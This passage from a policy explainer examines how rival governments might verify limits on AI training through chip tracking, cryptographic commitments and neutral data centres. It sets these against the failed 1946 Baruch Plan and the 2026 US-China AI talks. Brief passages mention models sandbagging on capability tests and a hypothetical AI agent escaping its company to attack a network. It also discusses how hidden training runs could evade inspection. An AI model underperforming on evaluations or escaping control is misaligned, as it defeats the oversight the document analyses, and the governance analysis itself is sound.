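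These methods are simple, and governments have long experience with them. They would also protect the technical layers, because anyone who wanted to sabotage a sensor or alter a chip's design would need help. But nobody can say in advance how well they will work. A small, loyal and closely watched team might never produce a whistleblower.

Scher and Thiergart add two methods that need less new technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost at once if governments let them in. This would show that the chips had stayed in place, but not what they were computing. Engineers could also limit the connections between groups of chips. In one example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry text for chatbot users, but not the much larger amounts of data needed to train a big model across many groups. Inspectors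 would have to check the cables but would not need to see any code.

### Checking the work without seeing the secrets

A government that let inspectors read its code and model weights would risk giving away the system the agreement was meant to control. Cryptography offers a way to avoid this risk. A computer can turn any file into a short string of characters called a commitment. The string does not reveal the file's contents, but changing even one number in the file would produce a different string. A developer can therefore commit to a file today and prove later that the file has not been altered.

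Harack and colleagues combine commitments with a neutral data centre that both governments build, inspect and guard. Suppose that China wants to check an American training run. The procedure might go like this:

1. During the run, trusted hardware in the American data centre makes commitments to the code, the training data and the weights at regular intervals. China receives only the strings.
2. China picks some intervals at random. The United States sends the real files for those intervals, encrypted, to the neutral data centre.
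3. Computers there confirm that the files match the strings.
4. They repeat a short piece of the training, starting from one saved set of weights, and check that the result is close to the next saved set.
5. They run China's tests on the files, for instance to see whether the data includes forbidden material. Only the verdict leaves the building.

China would not see the weights, and the United States could not train a model just to pass the tests because it would not see them. Both countries would examine the software beforehand and limit how much information could leave. Baker and colleagues suggest that the country being checked could control the exits and search people as they leave, while the country doing the checking runs the machines.

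Repeating a random sample is much cheaper than repeating the whole run. If a fraction f of the intervals is false and inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one false interval is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of the records are false, 300 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If only one in 10,000 is false, the chance falls to about 3 per cent, so the method is much better at detecting large-scale falsification than small. Someone might also invent false records that pass a simple repeat, and researchers are still developing tests to catch these.

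Even a perfect repeat would show only that the declared work took place. Inspectors would also have to account for the rest of the data centre's time to show that it did no other work. Colossus's 200,000 chips can do 144 million chip-hours of work in a 30-day month. If inspectors could account for 95 per cent of this from the declared jobs and the power readings, the remaining 5 per cent would equal 10,000 chips working all month. A hidden training run could be that large without contradicting the measurements. This margin would matter much more if dangerous systems came to need only thousands of chips rather than hundreds of thousands.

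Parts of this scheme exist. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have produced or announced chips with Confidential Computing, a feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without seeing each other's. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have used it in a pilot to test a model confidentially. Such a test is much harder between rival states than between a company and a friendly government, because each state would have its best hackers attack the system. No one has yet built a neutral data centre for rival states, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

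### What has the other side learned?

If all these instruments worked, inspectors would know how many chips a country had and roughly what they had done, but they still might not know how close the country was to superintelligence. The same amount of compute can produce a mediocre system or an extraordinary one, depending on the training method. Researchers could discover a much better method in small experiments without changing the building or its electricity use.

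Testing finished models would help somewhat. Any model a government declared could be tested at the neutral data centre, but the government might hold back a better one. The tests are also unreliable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), an update of Scher and Thiergart's report, finds that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. A capable model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

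Inspectors who looked only for training runs would also miss a stolen system. They might notice the chips running it, but a country needs far fewer chips to run a few copies than to serve millions of customers. Baker and colleagues focus on uses that occupy thousands of chips for several months, but admit that even a few running copies of a system may be dangerous.

A government can prove that it has built something by demonstrating it, but it has no comparable way to prove that none of its researchers has had a certain idea. The best evidence about what a state has learned therefore comes from people who work for it. Even good agencies can miss important documents, as they did in Iraq and Libya, and the crucial document in an AI project might be only a few pages long.

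### Many sites, home-made chips and better algorithms

The methods for finding data centres work best if superintelligence needs one enormous site. Three developments could change that.

The first is training spread over many sites. Developers have become better at linking distant data centres, so a large run may no longer need a large building. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that spreading the work will soon reduce efficiency only slightly, and conclude that rules would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Scher and Thiergart give distributed training as one reason to track chips instead of looking for buildings. A thousand small sites are hard to see from space, but someone still has to buy chips for them. Running many sites also involves more people, so whistleblowers remain useful.

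Chip tracking would be weaker if a country could make advanced chips in secret, because those chips would not appear in anyone's sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is infeasible now for frontier chips because the factories are too large and complicated, and they expect that to remain true for some years. China makes AI chips in publicly known factories, but counting those chips would require China's agreement. Powerful gaming chips are another gap in tracking, because the best are nearly as capable as AI chips and far more people own them.

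Better algorithms are the most serious problem, because they make every other method less useful. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor r each year, and the hardware and training time stay the same, the power needed after t years is

P(t) = P(0) ÷ rᵗ.

A training run that needs 900 MW today, a little less than the capacity of Colossus 2, would need 100 MW in two years if requirements fall threefold a year, or 25 MW if they fall sixfold. It would fall below 10 MW, the level at which Clymer's program began to miss data centres, after about four years at the threefold rate or two and a half at the sixfold rate. More efficient chips would shorten both times.

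Estimates of the rate differ enormously because they describe different situations. Stix and colleagues use the threefold rate for progress so far. At the ninefold rate they imagine with AI doing research, the 900 MW run would need only 11 MW after two years. After Forethought's hundred-thousandfold gain in a single year, it would need 9 kilowatts, enough for about six chips, which no inspectorate could find. Neither of the two higher figures is a measurement, but an agreement on superintelligence would have to work in the situation they describe.

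The calculation also leaves some hope of finding a secret programme. It starts from a system that takes 900 MW to train now, and nobody has built superintelligence with that much power. If the first superintelligence would take 9,000 MW with today's methods, it would still take 1,000 MW after two years of threefold annual gains in efficiency. To be first, a secret programme would also have to keep up with the open ones, which benefit from better algorithms and keep building larger data centres. It could do this in a small building only if it found methods that nobody else had.

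A limit on compute would therefore have to fall over time, and every reduction would bring more sites under the rules. The limits in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare already differ by a factor of 1,000. The strictest proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), calls for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, restrict dangerous research and monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100 chips. Satellites could not find 16 chips, so the agreement would depend almost entirely on knowing who had bought them.

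Baker and colleagues doubt that any verification system could keep AI below a fixed limit indefinitely. They think governments could use one to monitor the most advanced AI, so that they understand each new capability and can prepare defences before it spreads. Restrictions on chip production or on large experiments could give governments more time, but would place a heavy burden on ordinary users of AI.

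### How confident could a government be?

Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing if they adopted them today, but could after five years of serious effort. This estimate is cautious because they assume rapid algorithmic progress, easily divided training runs and governments with military secrets to protect. It also depends on money and political will that governments have not yet provided. The table extends their judgement to the three tasks, with rough confidence levels based on the evidence above.

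| Task | At the end of 2026 | After about five years of serious work |
|---|---|---|
| **Finding a new, undeclared site as large as Colossus** | Probable before it opens, but not certain | Very likely if inspectors track chips from the factory |
| **Finding a hidden site below 10 MW** | Unlikely without an informant | Possible if its chips are new, doubtful if they are old |
| **Checking what a declared site computes** | Low confidence, mostly from staff and spies | Fairly high for large training runs, low for small ones |
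| **Knowing what a state has learned** | Low confidence | Still low |

The first row covers only new sites. The United States and China already have large data centres, and either could start a secret programme in one. At present a rival would have to learn of it from a person or an intercepted message. Better satellites would not reveal such a programme, but sensors and taps inside the data centres might.

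Five years of work starting now would finish at the end of 2031, a year after Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence. A government that takes his date seriously cannot wait for the complete system. It could begin with the methods that are nearly ready, such as counting chips, protecting whistleblowers and putting cameras in declared data centres, and add sensors as engineers learn to trust them. Counting chips early would be especially valuable, because each year's unrecorded sales add to the number inspectors must later find.

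A shared project would be easier to check than a ban. Harack and colleagues judge that agreements to pool resources can already be verified, since members of a joint institution can normally see how it uses their contributions. A member such as Britain or Japan could have its own staff in the project's data centres and would not need to infer the work from power use. But those staff could not tell whether another member was also running a project at home. If the members had promised to build superintelligence only together, they would still need to search each other's territory for chips.

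## Would rival governments agree to share control?

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand them over to an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the offer and tested its own bomb three years later. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to talk about the dangers of AI, but neither has offered to share control of superintelligence or to let the other inspect its data centres.

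### The plans of 1946

In December 1945 Stalin agreed to the creation of a United Nations commission on atomic energy. To prepare for it, the US government set up a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. J. Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who drafted the committee's plan, finished in March 1946. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls the plan the most detailed American proposal of the period.

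The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that inspectors alone could not keep atomic energy peaceful, so it proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and do all the work that had military uses. Countries could still run power stations under licence, using material that the authority had treated to make it useless for bombs. This treatment is not technically possible, although the experts believed it would work. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no government would gain too much by seizing the ones on its soil if the arrangement collapsed. MacAskill's plan to put half of a shared project's data centres outside the United States has a similar purpose.

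President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," Baruch told the UN commission on 14 June 1946, as Williams (2005) recounts. His version kept the international authority but left mining and refining to private companies. It also added that a country that broke the rules would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and that no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment.

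The order of the steps mattered as much as the penalties. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end and could keep making them for most of the process. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn where the Soviet uranium was and then pull out, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, saw the problem at the time and compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its uranium supplies and of its scientific progress. Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to reveal both its supplies and its progress before the United States decided whether to continue.

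Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with disarmament first. Countries would destroy all their atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. Only the United States had atomic bombs, so it would have had to disarm before it had any assurance that the Soviet Union was not building one. Historians believe Moscow expected a refusal and made the proposal mainly for propaganda.

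In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The abstentions ended the plan, because an international authority that could not operate in the Soviet Union could not assure anyone that the Soviets were not building a bomb.

### Why international control failed

One explanation is that Stalin would never have agreed. He fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, did not seem to fear an arms race, and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

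A second explanation is that the United States was to blame. Its army was shrinking, and many officials thought they needed the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. They also expected to stay ahead. General Groves thought the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the high-grade uranium to catch up soon, and American planners assumed in one war plan that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. The scientific officials Vannevar Bush and James Conant had made a much more accurate estimate in September 1944, when they warned that other countries could catch up within four years. By the middle of 1946 the administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating mainly so that the Soviet Union would get the blame.

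Other critics have blamed poor diplomacy. Baruch knew little about atomic energy and picked friends who knew little more to advise him. He made abolishing the veto his main demand, although Wallace and Acheson pointed out that the veto hardly mattered. If a country broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, even by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided. Baruch had little room to compromise because he had told the American public that abolishing the veto was essential.

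Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have been enough. They think any inspections thorough enough to satisfy the United States would have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to its existence, because inspectors could have located its atomic plants for American bombers. The Soviet government also expected the United States and its allies to dominate any international authority, as they dominated the UN. MacAskill's project, with 52 per cent of the equity in American hands, would give China a similar reason for suspicion.

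Soviet records are less complete than American ones, so the account of Stalin's motives is less certain. But Zaidi and Dafoe list several changes that might have made a deal possible, such as Stalin dying in 1945 or less conflict over Europe and Asia. Terms that required similar concessions from each side would also have been easier to find if the two countries had been equal in both atomic and conventional weapons. On that view, the American atomic monopoly was an obstacle to sharing control.

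### Winning first and offering terms later

Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that the United States should make a deal with China once it is clear that America will win the race to superintelligence. This would repeat the American position of 1946 in a stronger form. China would get the same peaceful benefits he would offer any country that gave up its own project, along with a promise that the United States would not interfere in its affairs. He expects China to accept because it would know it could not win.

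The leading country would give up less under Aschenbrenner's plan than under Baruch's. Baruch promised that the United States would eventually hand over its bombs, whereas under Aschenbrenner's plan it would keep its superintelligence and share some of the proceeds. China's safety would therefore depend on an American promise that China could not enforce.

The American monopoly on the bomb was also less useful in negotiations than American officials had hoped. Secretary of State James Byrnes at first took a hard line with the Soviet Union, and accepted international control only after he found that the bomb was not winning him concessions. Stalin could refuse because he expected to build his own bomb and had a much larger army in the meantime. Aschenbrenner's answer is that a superintelligence could defeat the larger army too. But with a lead that decisive, China would be surrendering rather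 than agreeing to share control, and with any smaller lead, China could refuse as Stalin did.

The most dangerous time would be just before the lead became decisive, when China could still act. When only the United States had atomic bombs, the leader was the one that considered attacking. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum to the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. The United States did not try this, partly because the public was tired of war and partly because it had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and did not know where many of the targets were. In a race to superintelligence, the country that was behind would have the stronger motive to strike, and the leader's largest data centres would be easy to find.

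### How inspection can help an attacker

Katzke and Futerman use the work of the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, whose *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) argues that the problem with inspecting Stalin's Soviet Union has prevented most agreements to limit weapons. Two sides will not reach a deal if no level of inspection is both revealing enough for one and safe enough for the other.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. In each period, a secret effort succeeds with probability λ. If it has not succeeded, the other state detects it with probability τ. Let S be the benefit that the cheat loses if the deal collapses, G what it gains by succeeding, and k the cost of trying. Leaving out the model's discount on future gains, the state will keep its word only if

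[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the chance that the effort becomes known, either because it succeeds or because it is detected, multiplied by what the cheat would then lose. The right side is the cheat's expected gain.

Suppose that λ is 0.1, S is 2 and k is 0.2. The deal holds if the chance of detection is at least 44 per cent for a gain of 12, or at least 89 per cent for a gain of 20. With a gain of 25, even certain detection would not be enough, because the cheat would still have a 10 per cent chance of finishing before anyone could respond.

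These invented numbers illustrate why superintelligence would be so hard to control by treaty. A government that cheated could gain enormously from a decisive lead, and an intelligence explosion would raise its chance of finishing quickly. But a government that thinks it might lose control of a secret superintelligence and be destroyed by it will see less to gain from cheating and more to lose if the deal collapses. This is another way of describing the trust dilemma, and it makes governments' beliefs about the danger as important as the quality of the inspectors.

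Coe and Vaynman examine both failures and successes. After the Gulf War, Iraq blocked inspectors from Saddam Hussein's palaces and from the office that handled his personal security. American officials took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons. But the United States was also trying to overthrow him, the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams, and the office that guarded him had also concealed his weapons programmes. Inspections thorough enough to show that Iraq had disarmed would also have shown his enemies how to reach him.

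Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit their battleships but not their armies and air forces. Battleships took years to build in open dockyards, so spies could count them without the help of inspectors. Checking armies and aircraft would have required inspectors to visit, and Britain refused because its stocks had fallen dangerously low. One minister worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which was relying on Britain for protection. A weak state can therefore have as much reason to refuse inspections as a strong state with secrets.

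The best precedent for an agreement on AI is the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles on land. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept them itself. The negotiators settled on more limited inspections and a sensor at a missile factory. The sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments judged they would catch enough of them.

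### When AI inspection might be safe enough

A power sensor that can tell training from other work, or a neutral data centre that releases only a verdict, would let inspectors check compliance with an AI agreement without exposing secrets, as the factory sensor did for missiles. Under one rule that Baker and colleagues consider, governments would agree to test every new frontier model for how much it would help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors would need to confirm that the developer had tested the right model and that it had passed, but they would not need to see the weights.

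This approach has a better chance if there are no military secrets for inspectors to find. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites and separately from data centres that do other work. The location of a large data centre is usually visible in satellite images anyway, so admitting inspectors would reveal less than it would have in the Soviet Union in 1946. Inspectors might still learn about the cooling, the guards and the computer network, which would help a saboteur.

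Dual use makes agreement harder. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that governments want to restrain a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. The great powers had this problem with aircraft between the world wars, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. A data centre can switch from civilian to military work even faster, by loading different software.

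Sensors would also be of little use at sites that no government wants to open to inspection. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend this gap, arguing that Iran would probably have rejected a deal that helped the United States target its bases. An AI agreement might have to exempt military and intelligence data centres for the same reason, and a government would be most likely to put a secret programme there. The exemption would be tolerable if each side could count the chips entering the other's exempt sites and keep the number well below what a dangerous training run needed. If better algorithms made a few thousand chips enough for such a run, the exemption would become a serious weakness.

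Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect both sides and report only whether each was complying. Both governments would have to trust it to expose cheating and keep everything else secret. That trust will be harder to win because the CIA used UN weapons inspections to spy on Iraq in the 1990s.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held a summit in Washington in late September. They established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The American government uses "Super Intelligence" here to mean AI in general. The two governments scheduled the next exchange for November and separately agreed to sign a memorandum on communication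 between their armed forces in a crisis.

An incident channel could be valuable if, say, an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese network, because Washington could explain that it had not ordered the attack. But each government would choose what to report, and the channel would give the other no way to verify it.

Trump did not want to go further. "I'm not looking to open it up," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the United States led by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and would not be "putting on brakes". In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a leader readily joins a pause because it is already likely to win. Trump drew the opposite conclusion from his country's lead, as many American officials had in 1946.

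The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details. More than a week later, Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

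Bessent's wording leaves open which military actions count as major and what a human would have to do to be involved. An officer who spends a few seconds approving a computer's targets might count as involved. More importantly, the understanding concerns how armies use AI, not who builds it, so either country could keep to it while secretly training a superintelligence.

The governments have not pooled money, staff or computers in a shared project, and they have not announced a limit on AI development or a right to inspect each other's data centres. The talks could still help build the trust that an agreement to share control would need, and regular meetings give each government a place to propose one.

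Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit, which Trump is due to host near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi planned to come, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). On 4 December, however, he told reporters that China would be represented but did not say by whom, according to *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026). The summit's main topics are deregulation, energy and new technologies.

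### The chip rule of the same week

On 16 November, as Trump set off for China, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. The rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Renting had become an important way around the ban on selling such chips to China. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh cites an estimate that rented chips could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

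Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to a company based in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so a customer cannot avoid it by splitting work among several sites. If a data centre refuses to name its customers, the law presumes the supplier knows that one of them is forbidden.

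The limit also covers chips already installed. A foreign data centre that later starts serving a Chinese company on this scale must get permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

A site with 750 chips uses about one megawatt, too little for satellites to find reliably, so American officials will have to rely on sales and customer records. Those records could one day help to verify an agreement, since they would show where many chips went and who was using them. For now, the United States will use them to learn more about Chinese computing abroad, while China will learn nothing new about American computing. Wallace criticised the same imbalance in the Baruch Plan.

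The rule could help bring about a deal, because Washington could offer to relax the limits in return for inspections. But it could also make a deal harder by giving China another reason to make its own chips, which are harder to track. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures that week. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes Xi's warm welcome for Trump as an attempt to prevent further controls. Bessent, who announced the understanding on military AI, runs one of the departments that helped write the rule.

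### Proposals for slowing down together

Several people have proposed steps that go further than talks but stop short of a shared project. In September Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and employees of AI companies made a similar appeal in the letter "Pacing the Frontier". In November Amodei made a more specific proposal, to wait 60 to 90 days before building on a new model.

A waiting period would have the most effect when progress was fastest. If AI researchers could build a new generation of models every 30 days, a 90-day wait would stretch each cycle to 120 days and cut the number of generations from about twelve a year to three. But a country that ignored the rule would move four times as fast as one that obeyed it. Within the United States, officials could enforce the wait with laws and inspections, but rival governments would each have to know every use the other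 made of a new model, even by a few researchers on a small number of chips. Scher and Thiergart think that checking all the uses of a model would probably require extensive access to the developer and tight security around its work.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, which would monitor groups of as few as 16 chips, would replace the waiting period with a ban on large training runs. A limit on training is easier to check than a limit on use because large runs occupy many chips for months. But inspectors would have to look almost everywhere, including places where governments keep other secrets.

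| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What each side would have to show the other |
|---|---|---|
| **Incident channel** | Agreed in September | Only what it chooses to report |
| **Humans in military decisions** | Announced in November | Nothing so far, though a real check would expose military command systems |
| **Wait before using a new model to build the next** | Proposed for companies | All uses of its newest models |
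| **Ban on large training runs** | Draft agreement | Nearly all its advanced chips |
| **Shared project including both countries** | Proposed, with no government committed | The work itself, and proof that it has no secret rival at home |

The measures the two governments have accepted require them to reveal almost nothing. This fits Coe and Vaynman's theory but is weak evidence for it, since Trump and Xi may instead have avoided inspections because they do not think superintelligence is near.

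Governments could start with the easiest checks, such as counting the chips in their largest data centres, before they agreed on a limit. But any sequence of steps helps one side first, which is the problem that ruined the plans of 1946. A fairer sequence would have each country open a similar number of sites at the same time, so that neither could collect the other's secrets and then withdraw.

### What Beijing says it wants

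Chinese statements favour cooperation on safety in general terms. After the Shenzhen meeting, the state news agency Xinhua said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". In its account of the talks, China promised more cooperation on AI and a plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability".

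"Human control" could mean anything from better testing to a ban on superintelligence, and it leaves open which humans would have control, so a government that secretly built an obedient superintelligence could claim to have kept it under human control. The phrase is still useful to negotiators, because a Chinese official who wanted to propose limits could point out that Xi had already endorsed the purpose of those limits.

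China's main institutional proposal is a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang put forward at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. China suggested basing it in that city. Chinese officials presented it as a way to coordinate rules and help poorer countries benefit from AI, so that a few countries and companies would not keep the technology to themselves. As proposed, it would be a forum for cooperation and would neither train frontier systems nor police them.

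The proposal suits China, which faces American chip controls, because an organisation committed to wide access could put pressure on Washington to relax them. The proposal could still be sincere, since the American proposals of 1946 also served American interests and some of the people who wrote them believed in them. A better test of Beijing's intentions would be whether it let foreign inspectors into a Chinese data centre in return for access to an American one. Neither government has publicly offered such an exchange.

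### What smaller countries can do

The votes of smaller countries could not save the Baruch Plan, because the Soviet Union, whose agreement mattered most, abstained. The great powers also did not always invite their allies to the talks. Byrnes left France out of the Moscow conference of December 1945, which offended the French and let Stalin pose as their friend by inviting them to later conferences. Countries that want a say in an American-Chinese agreement on AI will probably need to control something that both sides want.

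Countries that make chips, or the machines that print them, have the most to bargain with. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could ask for inspection rights, or a share in a joint project, in exchange for continued supplies. This would be risky, since most of them depend on the United States for defence. Acting together would make it harder for Washington to punish one of them, but they would have to agree on what they wanted.

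Countries that host data centres have less power than the United States or China, but they have useful information. The new American rule requires export licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If other host countries collected the same figures and shared them with Washington and Beijing, they would have the start of a register that neither superpower controlled.

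A smaller country could also host the neutral data centre that rival inspectors would need, or provide the inspectors. Singapore, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggested for MAGIC, is an obvious candidate. Hosting a data centre used only for inspections would be safer than hosting the world's only superintelligence project, because a country that seized it would get some encrypted files and test equipment rather than a finished system.
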